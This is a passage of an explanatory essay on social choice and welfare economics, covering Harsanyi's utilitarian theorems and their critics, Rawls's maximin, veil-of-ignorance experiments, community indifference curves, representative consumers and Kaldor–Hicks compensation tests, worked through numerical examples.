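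Harsanyi called these impartial judgements a person's "ethical" preferences, and called the rest of what the person wants "subjective" preferences. A rich man may disapprove of an unequal distribution of income and still prefer it, or even fight for it, because he benefits. Harsanyi thought this morally regrettable but not inconsistent. He counted Arrow's "values" as subjective preferences, even though they can include a person's views about fairness.

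### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi described his test in a two-page note in 1953. To judge a policy impartially, a person asks what he would choose if he had an equal chance of landing in any position in society. The economist William Vickrey had suggested much the same test in 1945. In 1960 Vickrey compared the chooser to an immigrant deciding between countries without knowing what he would earn in each.

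Mongin (2001) points out in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that Vickrey's immigrant keeps his own tastes, whereas Harsanyi's observer takes on other people's tastes along with their circumstances. In Cy's place, the observer would judge the ban as Cy does, even if his own tastes would make him hate it. This makes him more impartial than the immigrant, but his comparisons are also harder. In an example of Sen's, he has to decide whether it is worse to eat pork as a devout Muslim or beef as a devout Hindu.

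Choosing a policy is now a gamble, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in 1944 how to use gambles to measure utility. Suppose Ana is indifferent between delay for certain and a gamble with a 5/9 chance of release and a 4/9 chance of a ban. Delay then lies 5/9 of the way from her worst policy to her best, which fits the utilities 1, 6 and 10. The labels 1, 2 and 3 record the same ordering but no longer fit, because they put delay halfway.

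This method works for anyone whose preferences over gambles are complete and transitive and meet two more conditions. First, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles must not reverse the person's preference between them. Second, if the person prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the first and third must be exactly as good to them as the second. Such a person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

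Ben's preferences over gambles determine the proportions of his scale but not its size, so 1, 5, 4 and 2, 10, 8 still describe the same preferences. The observer sets the size by comparing gambles over whose place to take. Suppose he is indifferent between being Cy under release and a gamble with a 4/9 chance of being Ana under release and a 5/9 chance of being Ben under release. Since 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 1 = 5, this puts Cy's 5 on the same scale as Ana's 10 and Ben's 1.

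The observer has an equal chance of being each person, so his expected utility from release is (10 + 1 + 5) / 3, or 5.33, compared with 4.67 from delay and 3.67 from the ban. With equal chances, expected utility is the same as average utility, and for a fixed number of people the average ranks policies in the same order as the sum. The observer therefore picks release, which the utilitarian function also ranks highest.

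### A sum without an observer

Harsanyi's 1955 article also contains an argument, now called the aggregation theorem, that doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. Harsanyi assumes that each individual's preferences over gambles satisfy expected utility theory, that the social ranking of gambles does too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The "social" ranking is again some actual person's moral ranking.

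Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example of two people dividing fruit. The same reasoning works for Ana and Ben if we measure each person's utility on a scale from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Let W(a, b) be the social utility when Ana's utility is a and Ben's is b, with W(0, 0) = 0.

1. Compare two coin tosses. One leads to (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other leads to (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Either way, Ana has an even chance of a or 0, and Ben has an even chance of b or 0. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so society is too.
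2. Society ranks gambles by expected utility. Half of W(a, b) must therefore equal half of W(a, 0) plus half of W(0, b), which means that W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).
3. By the way her scale works, Ana is indifferent between getting a for certain and having a probability a of her best outcome. Ben stays at 0 in both cases and doesn't mind. So W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0), and by the same argument W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1).

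Social utility is therefore a times one fixed number plus b times another, and those numbers are the weights. The argument assumes that any outcome for Ana can be combined with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this without mentioning it, as Michael Resnik noticed in 1983. The theorem still holds without the assumption, but more than one set of weights may then fit the same ranking. The indifference condition alone also doesn't rule out negative weights, so Harsanyi needed something closer to the full Pareto principle to exclude them.

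Ana's weight, W(1, 0), measures how good it is for Ana to have her best outcome while Ben has his worst. Their preferences over gambles don't determine that number. Equal weights of 1 for Ana, Ben and Cy satisfy the theorem and rank release above a ban. Weights of 1, 3 and 3 also satisfy it, but they rank the ban higher.

One could add a premise that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this makes the weights equal, but only if we can already compare different people's wellbeing. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* remarks that Harsanyi saw no need for an extra assumption about equality. He thought rational impersonal preferences already led to the average, so the equal weights come from the observer's equal chances.

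Some critics reject the comparison of the coin tosses in the first step. Suppose that a and b are both 1. One toss then always leaves Ana and Ben equally well off, while the other toss always leaves one person with everything and one with nothing. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the toss with the equal outcomes, even though Ana and Ben each consider the two tosses equally good. Matthew Adler, an American legal scholar, accepts the Pareto principle for outcomes but not for gambles. A defender of Harsanyi can ask whom this preference for equality is supposed to benefit. Harsanyi wanted moral judgements to depend only on individuals, and not on "the separate interests of a superindividual state".

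Peter Diamond raised a different problem in 1967. Suppose only one person can have a medical treatment, and society is indifferent between giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ana, although many people would find the toss fairer. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the accident of birth had already given everyone an equal chance, but Ben already knows the result of that lottery. The philosopher John Broome's better answer is that being denied a fair chance is itself bad for Ben. If so, Ben is worse off without a toss than after losing one, and this difference can be included when applying the theorem.

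### Three impartial observers

The averaging observer cares only about expected utility, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is as good to him as 5 for certain. Suppose that the numbers for Ana, Ben and Cy measure each person's wellbeing, and that other observers are more cautious about risks to wellbeing. One of them takes the square root of each number before adding, so he would prefer any certain amount above 2.5 to the even chance of 10 or 0. Another considers only the worst position he might occupy.

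| Observer | Release | Delay | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the numbers | 5.33 | 4.67 | 3.67 | Release |
| Adds their square roots | 6.40 | 6.42 | 5.45 | Delay |
| Looks at the worst place | 1 | 3 | 1 | Delay |

All three know the same facts and have the same chance of being each person, but they do not all choose the same policy. The square-root observer's choice is also very close. If he were slightly less cautious and raised numbers to the power of 0.52 rather than 0.5 (the square root), he would prefer release.

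Impartiality does rule out the ban, though. Ranked from worst to best, the places under delay offer 3, 5 and 6, and those under the ban offer 1, 4 and 6. Delay is better in the worst and middle places and equal in the best, so no observer with equal chances who prefers more wellbeing to less would choose the ban, however cautious he was. Release offers 1, 5 and 10, which is worse than delay at the bottom and better at the top, so the choice between those two depends only on the observer's attitude to risk.

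### What the numbers measure

Sen objected in 1976 that Harsanyi's theorems were not really about utilitarianism, and John Weymark later formalized the objection. A utilitarian wants to add up wellbeing, whereas Harsanyi's theorems add up numbers that represent how people rank gambles. Expected utility theory doesn't show that the two are the same. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, give the example of people whose wellbeing is the cube of the utility inferred from how they rank gambles. Adding up their utilities would then mean adding up the cube roots of their wellbeing.

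The objection also applies to the example. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy are themselves cautious, and each judges gambles by the square root of his or her own wellbeing. Their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are then these square roots. Someone who adds them, as Harsanyi recommended, would pick delay, while a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing would pick release.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think the theorem is still important, because it ties a view about risk to a view about inequality. If five units of wellbeing for certain are exactly as good for a person as an even chance of ten or nothing, then five units each for two people are exactly as good as ten for one and nothing for the other. If the certain five are better for the person, the equal division is better for the pair. This second view, called prioritarianism, gives more weight to a gain in wellbeing when it goes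 to someone worse off.

Broome replies to Sen that we may have no clear idea of amounts of wellbeing. The philosopher Hilary Greaves compares this to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which one fits through a door, but "twice as big" might refer to the length of a side or to the volume. If amounts of wellbeing are similarly vague, we can define them by gambles. When an even chance of a ban or release is as good for someone as delay, the step from the ban to delay counts as equal to the step from delay to release. Harsanyi's sum is then a sum of wellbeing by definition.

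People can reject this definition and measure wellbeing in other ways. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, which assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. Adler prefers to rank changes directly, by asking whether moving from a ban to delay is a bigger improvement for a person than moving from delay to release. If the methods give different numbers for Ana, Ben and Cy, two utilitarians who both add up wellbeing can still recommend different policies.

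### Rawls and the worst place

John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing who they were, but in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he reached a different answer. Behind his "veil of ignorance", people do not know the odds of ending up in any particular position, and he saw "no objective grounds" for assuming that the odds were equal. Rawls also thought that people should not gamble when choosing the basic institutions they would have to live under. They would first secure equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

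Rawls measured how well off people were by what he called primary goods, such as income, opportunities and the social basis of self-respect, rather than by utility. Ranking outcomes by the lowest utility among Ana, Ben and Cy is therefore only a rough version of his view. Economists usually call this rule maximin because it maximises the minimum.

Harsanyi thought maximin was an absurd way to make decisions. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, he imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that he could take only by flying there. The plane might crash, so a person who looks only at the worst possible outcome has to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Rawls had already said he meant maximin for the basic structure of society, not for everyday choices. That answers the job example, but it doesn't explain why a tiny loss to the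 worst-off should outweigh any gain to everyone else when the choice concerns basic institutions.

In a later essay Harsanyi warned that redistribution on Rawls's maximin principle could be so extreme that it might lead to civil war. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark answer that economists have often used maximin to work out the best income tax without getting extreme results. They argue that the rich have to keep enough to make earning it worthwhile, which protects them "better than an army", but allow that other policies might still have the consequences Harsanyi feared.

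Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about whether an observer should assume he has an equal chance of being anyone, and about how he should choose given the chances. Mongin notes that Rawls's followers sometimes conflate the two questions. An observer can accept equal chances but be more cautious than expected utility theory allows. He can also accept the theory but doubt that the chances are equal, since not knowing who he will be is different from knowing that every possibility is equally likely.

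Mongin finds that if observers form their own probabilities, the weights follow those probabilities. Suppose that an observer gives himself one chance in seven of being Ana, three in seven of being Ben and three in seven of being Cy, perhaps because he has noticed that people with tastes like Ben's and Cy's are more common. His expected utility is 4 from release, 4.29 from delay and 4.43 from the ban. He therefore chooses the ban, which no observer with equal chances would choose, and his weights are those of the evaluator who counted Ben and Cy three times. If we insist that an impartial observer must treat the three people alike, we assume the equal weights that the argument was supposed to justify.

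### Whose impartiality?

Prasanta Pattanaik was already concerned about differences in attitudes to risk in 1968. People vary in how much risk they are willing to take, and impartiality doesn't determine which of them is right. If Ana is more willing to take risks than Ben, she may recommend release and he may recommend delay, even when both honestly consider what it would be like to be each of the three people.

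Pattanaik suggested applying the aggregation theorem again, to the observers' moral rankings. Mongin finds this unconvincing, because it would settle a moral disagreement by looking for unanimity among people who hold different moral views. The theorem would also leave the observers' weights undetermined, as it did those of Ana, Ben and Cy. An evaluator would again have to decide how much the cautious observer should count against the averaging one.

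The observers may not need weights to decide this case. None of the three in the table would choose the ban, so they could hold a majority vote between release and delay, which delay would win two to one. But the result depends on which observers are included. With two more averaging observers, release would win three to two.

Observers can also disagree about whose place is better, even when no risk is involved. In Mongin's adaptation of a La Fontaine fable, a rich but anxious banker might prefer to be poor and light-hearted, while a cheerful shoemaker would rather be rich and worried. Both know exactly what each life is like, including the tastes that go with it, so better information would not make them agree.

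Harsanyi answered that psychological laws determine how much satisfaction a person with given tastes gets from given circumstances. Anyone who knew the laws would calculate the same amounts, so he concluded that all observers would have the same utility function. He admitted that nobody has this knowledge, but took the remaining disagreement as a sign that psychology was not advanced enough.

Mongin objects that observers can agree on these amounts of satisfaction without having the same preferences. The banker and the shoemaker could agree that the shoemaker's desires are better satisfied and still differ over which life to choose. Harsanyi's argument gives each observer his own average unless we assume that all observers have the same preferences over whose place to take. Mongin calls this result the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem.

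One could instead treat the calculated satisfactions as amounts of wellbeing and add them up directly. Mongin thinks this could give a function that doesn't depend on the observer. But people would then have to judge the argument for it as a philosophical case for a particular measure of wellbeing and a particular way of combining the amounts, rather than as a theorem about what an impartial person prefers.

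d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, reach a similar view from the formal side. Before an ethical observer can apply a rule such as the sum, he has to choose utility functions that are comparable between people. When the policies differ in how they distribute income, that choice determines how much he objects to inequality. "Thoroughly rational observers can be in total disagreement" about it, they write, and the theory can show which value judgements are compatible but not which ones to make.

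Broome and Adler still think that an evaluator can defend a set of weights with reasons. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome restates Harsanyi's theorem in terms of what is good for people instead of what they prefer. The banker's wish to be a shoemaker then doesn't affect the ranking, which depends on how much good each life contains. If the numbers for Ana, Ben and Cy measure their good in Broome's sense, treating equal amounts equally means ranking the options by their sums, which puts release first.

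Adler defends a prioritarian function in *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019). He accepts that the choice of function belongs to the person making the evaluation, and he wants that person to compare possible principles with their consequences and revise them until they fit the person's considered judgements. He relies partly on the principle that moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if none is lost and the gap between them shrinks. Moving from release to delay does this for Ana and Ben, whose utilities go from 10 and 1 to 6 and 5, but it also lowers Cy's from 5 to 3. If we add up the square roots of their utilities, the transfer from Ana to Ben raises the total by 0.52 and Cy's loss lowers it by 0.50, so delay ranks very slightly higher.

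Cy can argue with reasons like these. He can say that his loss should count for more, or that a benefit of 4 is worth the same whoever gets it, and Adler and Broome have written at length about such claims. This makes the evaluator's ranking more than a statement of taste. But one careful person can still accept it and another reject it, and here the two could recommend different policies.

### Behind a veil in the laboratory

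Even if philosophers disagree about what impartial people would choose, ordinary people might agree. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this with groups of five students, and reported the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992). The students learned about four principles for distributing income and discussed them. They then tried to choose one unanimously, knowing that it would affect their pay. Each student found out which income class he or she belonged to only afterwards, by a random draw.

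| Principle | Groups choosing it |
|---|---|
| Highest average income, with a guaranteed minimum | 63 (78%) |
| Highest average income | 10 (12%) |
| Highest average income, with a limit on the gap between top and bottom | 7 (9%) |
| Highest possible minimum income | 1 (1%) |

The groups agreed much more than the theorists had. They mostly rejected both maximising average income, which is closest to Harsanyi's rule, and maximising the lowest income, which is closest to Rawls's. Harsanyi averaged utility, not income, so this doesn't quite refute him. If an extra dollar matters more to a poor person, an observer who maximises average utility may well want a minimum income. The students had also talked to each other and had to agree unanimously, so the experiment shows what groups can agree on more clearly than what each person would have chosen alone.

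Laura Weidinger and colleagues used a different setting in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (PNAS, 2023), which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In the game version, players gathered wood with help from an AI assistant, and some group members had richer fields than others. Participants chose between a principle directing the assistant to help the worst-off and one directing it to produce the largest total, which meant helping players who already had good fields. Some chose before they knew their own position, and others afterwards.

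People behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew their position. They were also more likely to keep to their choice in a later round, when they knew how it would affect them and some had a selfish reason to change it. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference, and people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices. This fits poorly with Harsanyi's model, in which the observer needs to consider only his own interests under uncertainty. The veil seems to have made people think about fairness as well as their odds. But they did not all agree, and because they had only two principles to choose from, nobody could choose a guaranteed minimum combined with a high total.

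Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose that combination and then had to decide how high to set the minimum. If Ana, Ben and Cy applied the same principle to their utilities, a minimum of 1 would allow all three policies, and they would choose release because it has the highest average. A minimum of 2 would rule out release and the ban, leaving delay.

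## Can a society's consumption reveal what it prefers?

Economists usually learn what people prefer by watching what they buy. If Ana buys four loaves and one bottle of wine when she could have afforded two loaves and three bottles, economists infer that she prefers the first bundle. If she later buys the second bundle when she could have afforded the first, her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, and no fixed ranking fits them. Statisticians also record how much bread and wine a whole country buys. If those totals fitted a ranking, the ranking would be a fact about the society, and economists could find it without counting votes, making ethical judgments or imagining being someone else.

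### Curves for a whole country

Trade economists often draw such a ranking as a set of community indifference curves. Each curve joins the combinations of total quantities of goods that the economist treats as equally good for the country. In a 2017 essay, Lemieux gives the example of a society that is as well off with 40 million flat screens and 240 million turkeys as with 30 million screens and 400 million turkeys.

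The curves make it easy to argue for free trade. Suppose a country has 10 loaves and 10 bottles, and foreigners will give two bottles for a loaf. By exporting bread it can have 9 loaves and 12 bottles, or 8 and 14, and so on. If one of these combinations lies on a higher curve than 10 and 10, the country gains from trade.

This works only if there is a single curve through 10 loaves and 10 bottles. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only inhabitants and their tastes differ from those in the earlier examples. Ana's utility from x loaves and y bottles is x^(3/4)y^(1/4), and Ben's is x^(1/4)y^(3/4), so she cares more about bread and he more about wine. At the margin, one more loaf is worth 3y/x bottles to Ana and y/(3x) bottles to Ben.

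If Ana owns everything, the country's curve through 10 and 10 is her own, and its slope there is 3. If Ben owns everything, the slope is 1/3. Because the two curves have different slopes at the same point, they cross and rank other totals differently. Ana's utility from 8 loaves and 14 bottles is 9.2, less than the 10 she gets from 10 of each, while Ben's is 12.2. The exchange with the foreigners is therefore bad for the country if Ana owns everything and good if Ben does.

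If they share the goods and trade until neither can gain any more, the slope is (1 + 2s)/(3 − 2s), where s is Ana's share of the country's income. The slope is 1 when their incomes are equal and rises towards 3 as Ana's share grows. The value of a loaf to "the country" therefore ranges from a third of a bottle to three bottles, depending on how income is divided.

Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, proved that community indifference curves do not exist in general. *Social Welfare Function and Social Indifference Surfaces* (1971) shows that weakening Arrow's requirements for a social ranking does not make them exist, because an impossibility remains even for rules that rank only the total quantities of goods, rather than every way of dividing them.

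The same problem shows up in the statistics. If loaves and bottles cost £1 each and the country has £20 to spend, it buys 15 loaves and 5 bottles when Ana has all the money, and 5 loaves and 15 bottles when Ben has it. Someone who saw only the totals would think the country's tastes had changed, although neither Ana's nor Ben's had.

### When the totals look like one person's shopping

In special cases, the totals do fit one consumer's preferences. The simplest case is when everyone has the same homothetic tastes, meaning that at given prices, a person with twice the income would buy exactly twice as much of everything. Moving a pound from one person to another then changes who gets the goods but not the totals. Having the same tastes is not enough by itself, because a rich person and a poor person with the same tastes may still spend an extra pound differently.

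The economist William Gorman gave a more general condition in 1953. Suppose that person i's purchases of each good are

xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p)mᵢ,

where p stands for the prices and mᵢ for the person's income. The first term can differ from person to person, but b(p) must be the same for everyone. Lozada explains that economists call a graph of someone's purchases against income an Engel curve. Gorman's condition makes everyone's Engel curves for a good straight and parallel. Adding up the purchases of n people gives

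X = a₁(p) + ... + aₙ(p) + b(p)M,

where M is total income, so the division of income doesn't matter. Ana might buy six loaves plus a fifth of a loaf for every pound of her income, and Ben one loaf plus a fifth of a loaf for every pound of his. A transfer of £10 from Ana to Ben lowers her purchases by two loaves and raises his by two.

The condition requires a millionaire and a pauper to spend an extra pound in exactly the same way. The economist Michael Jerison calls communities that meet it "extremely implausible". In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that requiring the single consumer's preferences to have the same structure as those of the people she represents also puts strong restrictions on those people's utilities.

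People with different homothetic tastes can also consume like a single consumer if each person always gets a fixed share of total income. Ana spends three-quarters of her income on bread and Ben spends a quarter of his, and both spend the rest on wine. If they always have equal incomes, together they spend half on bread and half on wine, like one consumer with the utility √(xy), where x is bread and y is wine. If Ana always gets 80 per cent of the income, they spend 65 per cent on bread, like a consumer with the utility x^0.65 y^0.35, though neither Ana nor Ben has either of these tastes.

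These imaginary consumers are related to social welfare functions. At any given prices, Ana's and Ben's utilities are proportional to their incomes, so an evaluator who wanted to maximise the product of their utilities would divide income equally. An evaluator who raised Ana's utility to the fourth power before multiplying it by Ben's would choose the 80 per cent share for Ana. When Ana is rich, the totals fit a function that gives her extra weight, even if nobody thinks she deserves it.

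Economists call the imaginary person whose purchases match the totals a representative consumer. Suppose that Ana and Ben each own five of the ten loaves and five of the ten bottles, and the country opens to trade at two bottles per loaf:

| | Before trade | After trade |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's goods | 7.5 loaves, 2.5 bottles | 5.6 loaves, 3.8 bottles |
| Ben's goods | 2.5 loaves, 7.5 bottles | 1.9 loaves, 11.3 bottles |
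| Total | 10 loaves, 10 bottles | 7.5 loaves, 15 bottles |
| Ana's utility | 5.70 | 5.08 |
| Ben's utility | 5.70 | 7.19 |
| Representative consumer's utility | 10 | 10.6 |

Their incomes are equal before and after trade, so a representative consumer with utility √(xy) fits the totals in both cases and prefers trade. But the totals don't show that Ana is worse off, because bread has become more expensive and she buys more of it than she owns.

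### How irregular the totals can be

Without such conditions, there may be no consumer whose preferences fit the totals. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu investigated how much of the consistency of individual demand carries over to the total. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains their result in terms of excess demand, which is what people want to have at given prices minus what they already own. If every individual is a perfectly consistent textbook consumer, total excess demand has three properties:

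- It changes continuously as prices change.
- The goods people want to buy are worth the same as the goods they want to sell.
- It depends only on relative prices.

Debreu proved that any function with these three properties is the total excess demand of some group of textbook consumers, as long as no price is too close to zero, so the total need not have any other property. For example, a group of consistent people could together demand more bread as its price rises, then less, then more again as the price keeps rising. A society of such people can violate the weak axiom.

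Mantel showed that homothetic tastes alone don't rule this out. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that identical tastes alone don't either, even if incomes are nearly equal, so tastes have to be both homothetic and identical.

These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. Jerison notes that national consumption data rarely violate the axioms of revealed preference. But the data are a weak test in a country that grows richer every year, because buying this year's total consumption doesn't contradict last year's choice if people could not have afforded it then.

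A country's purchases could also fit a consistent ranking even if its members don't have consistent rankings themselves. Kirman describes a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which total demand becomes regular because people's tastes are so varied. This holds whether or not people maximise anything, as long as they stay within their budgets.

### A representative who disagrees with everyone

A representative consumer can match a society's total consumption exactly and still misrepresent its members' preferences. In an example Jerison constructed in 1984, the representative consumer prefers one situation to another, although every real person prefers the second. The conflict was tiny, since less than 0.5 per cent of total income would have been enough to make the representative consumer agree with everyone else.

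A representative consumer's welfare can differ greatly from that of the people it represents. Jerison's *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (1997) describes two people who always have equal incomes. When the price of one good doubles, each of them needs 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before, but their representative consumer needs only 12 per cent more. If the price doubled and everyone's income rose by 50 per cent, the representative consumer would be better off but both people would be worse off.

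An economist works out how much a price rise hurts someone from how much of the good the person buys. In Jerison's example, both people buy far less of the good once they are even slightly worse off than at the start. They need different amounts of compensation while the price is rising, but the same amount by the end. The representative consumer's compensation lies between the two amounts, so it is too little for one of them. That person cuts back sharply, which lowers total purchases and makes the next price rise appear less harmful than it is.

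Kirman thinks the representative consumer "deserves a decent burial", but Jerison thinks that would be going too far. Jerison's own example needs unusual tastes, and he shows that such conflicts must be small if the representative consumer has homothetic tastes, as in most models of the whole economy. If the representative consumer divides spending equally between two goods, doubling one price can produce an error of only about 6 per cent. In a calculation by Robert Lucas, the representative consumer would give up 42 per cent of initial consumption to raise consumption growth from 3 to 6 per cent. In Jerison's examples for this case, the conflict is less than 3.4 per cent.

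That is a good defence of Lucas's number against the charge that nobody shares the preference behind it, but it applies only when all the real people agree. When trade helps Ben and hurts Ana, the representative consumer can prefer either outcome and still agree with one of them.

James Dow and Sérgio Werlang proved in 1988 that if a representative consumer never contradicts a unanimous preference, the consumer's preferences match those of some social welfare function. Jerison points out that a planner may have a different function in mind. He also shows that a typical economy with more than two goods has no representative consumer.

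### Samuelson's family

After proving that community curves don't exist, Samuelson explained when a group can have well-behaved curves, using the example of a family. Economists routinely treat a household as one consumer, although a husband and wife may have tastes as different as Ana's and Ben's. Samuelson supposed that family members care about each other and agree on how much each one's consumption should count. They pool their money, divide it in the best way by that standard, and each spend their share freely. If they redivide the money whenever prices or the family's income change, the family's purchases fit the preferences of one consumer.

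The standard they agree on is a social welfare function for the family. In principle, a whole society could do the same. Suppose an evaluator wants to maximise the product of Ana's and Ben's utilities. Whatever the totals X and Y are, the best division gives Ana three-quarters of the bread and a quarter of the wine, and Ben the rest. The product is then a constant times XY. The curves along which XY stays the same never cross, so every pair of totals has a definite ranking. Other evaluators get other curves:

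| What the evaluator maximises | Bottles one more loaf is worth at 10 and 10 | 8 loaves and 14 bottles, compared with 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility only | 3 | Worse |
| Ana's utility to the fourth power, times Ben's | 1.86 | Worse |
| Ana's utility times Ben's | 1 | Better |
| Ben's utility only | 0.33 | Better |

A social welfare function has to be specified before a society's indifference curves can be derived. In *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, Jerison (2023) explains that if income is always divided in the way a planner considers best, society's total consumption matches that of a representative consumer with the planner's preferences.

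The transfers may have to change whenever prices do. If the evaluator uses the minimum and a loaf costs one bottle, Ana and Ben should have equal incomes. If the price of a loaf rises to four bottles, Ana should have twice as much income as Ben, because she spends a larger share of her income on bread. The transfers also have to be lump sums, which means people can't change what they pay or receive by working more or less. Otherwise they would adjust their behaviour and there might be less to divide.

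Even a family's consumption may not reveal what the family prefers. Pollak (2009), in *Samuelson's "Dr. Jekyll and Mrs. Jekyll" Problem*, discusses how hard it is to make a family's demand consistent with revealed preference. One possible solution he considers is Gary Becker's "rotten kid" model, in which a member of the family may act as a dictator.

### What Lemieux takes from the proof

In a 2017 essay, Lemieux calls social indifference curves unicorns and cites Samuelson's article as the proof that they do not exist. He allows for exceptions if everyone has the same homothetic tastes, or if the government continually redistributes income, at no cost, to maximise what it considers social welfare. He thinks neither assumption holds in the real world.

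Lemieux is right about community curves and that no government can make such transfers. This matters for how economists teach trade. He notes that a well-known textbook by Paul Krugman and two co-authors uses the curves, and that its footnote on the exceptions has the government maximising "its view of overall social welfare". An economist told him that the curves are a useful heuristic. They may help predict imports if income shares hardly change, but they can't show that Ana is better off with trade.

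The essay treats community curves and social indifference curves as the same thing, and so gives little attention to the second half of Samuelson's article. Samuelson first showed that an economist cannot derive such curves from total quantities alone. He then showed that well-behaved curves exist if someone supplies a social welfare function and income is distributed according to it. Lemieux mentions this as an unrealistic assumption, but it also means that the curves express the preferences of whoever supplied the function.

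Lemieux's list of two exceptions is incomplete. People can also have different tastes under Gorman's condition, or when their income shares are fixed and their tastes are homothetic. In 1997 Jerison gave an example of a representative consumer who never contradicts a unanimous preference, although no social welfare function would recommend the existing division of income. These cases are also unusual, so they don't justify the textbook diagrams.

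A social welfare function also ranks social states whether or not anyone carries out the transfers. An evaluator needs the transfers only to turn that ranking into a ranking of total quantities. In the trade example, an evaluator who can't redistribute anything can still compare the two outcomes. Trade raises the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities from 11.40 to 12.27 but lowers the minimum from 5.70 to 5.08, so an evaluator who ranks outcomes by the sum will favour trade and one who ranks them by the minimum will oppose it.

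Lemieux replied to a reader of his essay that someone can choose a preferred redistribution, but "this says nothing about what 'society' prefers". Samuelson, who thought of the social welfare function as a statement of somebody's ethics, could have agreed. Lemieux thinks the proof damages collectivism, because politicians can no longer appeal to society's preferences to override individual choices. But he mentions a suggestion by the historian of economics D. Wade Hands that Samuelson saw the proof as support for his own progressive views. If society had preferences over total quantities, someone could argue that the market delivers what society wants. The proof undermines both appeals equally, because the totals contain no ranking that the market or the government could claim to follow.

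### Compensation that nobody pays

Kaldor and Hicks tried to avoid choosing an evaluator by asking only whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers. Hicks hoped for conclusions that would hold whether "one is a liberal or a socialist" (quoted on the HET Website).

Trade passes Kaldor's test for Ana and Ben. After trade, each has an income worth 15 bottles. Ana would need 16.8 to be as well off as before, and Ben would need 11.9. If Ben gave Ana two bottles' worth of income, both would be better off than before trade, though the test doesn't require him to do so.

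Two plans for the country's farms show how the reversal Scitovsky found in 1941 arises. The bread plan produces 18 loaves and 10 bottles, and the wine plan produces 10 loaves and 18 bottles. They also leave Ana and Ben with different shares. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if the goods were divided differently.

| | Ana's goods | Ben's goods | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
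|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread plan | 9 loaves, 1 bottle | 9 loaves, 9 bottles | 5.20 | 9.00 |
| Wine plan | 9 loaves, 9 bottles | 1 loaf, 9 bottles | 9.00 | 5.20 |
| Wine plan, redivided | 7 loaves, 3 bottles | 3 loaves, 15 bottles | 5.66 | 10.03 |
| Bread plan, redivided | 15 loaves, 3 bottles | 3 loaves, 7 bottles | 10.03 | 5.66 |

Suppose the country starts with the bread plan. Moving to the wine plan helps Ana and hurts Ben, but redividing the wine plan's goods would make both better off than they are under the bread plan, so the move passes Kaldor's test. Once the country has the wine plan, redividing the bread plan's goods would make both better off than they are under the wine plan, so moving back also passes, and each plan counts as an improvement on the other under the test.

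The cause is the same as with the crossing curves. Ben, who values wine highly, is richer under the bread plan, so the extra wine from switching plans looks valuable. Ana is richer under the wine plan, so the extra bread from switching looks valuable. The test's result depends on the starting distribution of income, even though the test was meant to avoid judging distributions.

Under Hicks's version of the test, a change fails if the losers could bribe the winners to give it up. They could here, because redividing the bread plan's goods can make both people better off than under the wine plan. Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes both tests, which leaves the two plans unranked. Gorman showed in 1955 that this double test can still rank option G above D and D above F without ranking G above F.

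Samuelson had suggested a stricter test in 1950. Under this test, one situation is better than another only if, for every way of dividing the goods in the second, the first could make everyone better off. The test avoids contradictions but ranks few situations. It also still compares only possible divisions of the goods, so a country could pass by producing more of everything, even if it then let Ben keep nearly all of it.

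Hicks argued that if a society applied the test consistently, people who lost from one change would gain from others, so everyone would be better off in the long run. Little answered that nothing guarantees this. If Ana has little to sell and spends most of her income on bread, one policy after another might hurt her.

Kaldor defended the test more modestly, arguing that it shows only what is economically possible and leaves the choice to policymakers. This seems right, but accepting it means giving up the attempt to do without an evaluator. Governments still use versions of the test in cost–benefit analysis, so officials have to decide what to do about losses that nobody compensates.

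### Tastes, transfers and facts

If all the members of a society had the same tastes and owned the same things, they would gain or lose together. "Society prefers trade" could then be a simple fact, because the society would prefer whatever each member preferred. Identical tastes alone would not be enough. If Ana owned a bakery and Ben a vineyard, a higher price for bread would help her and hurt him even if they wanted the same goods.

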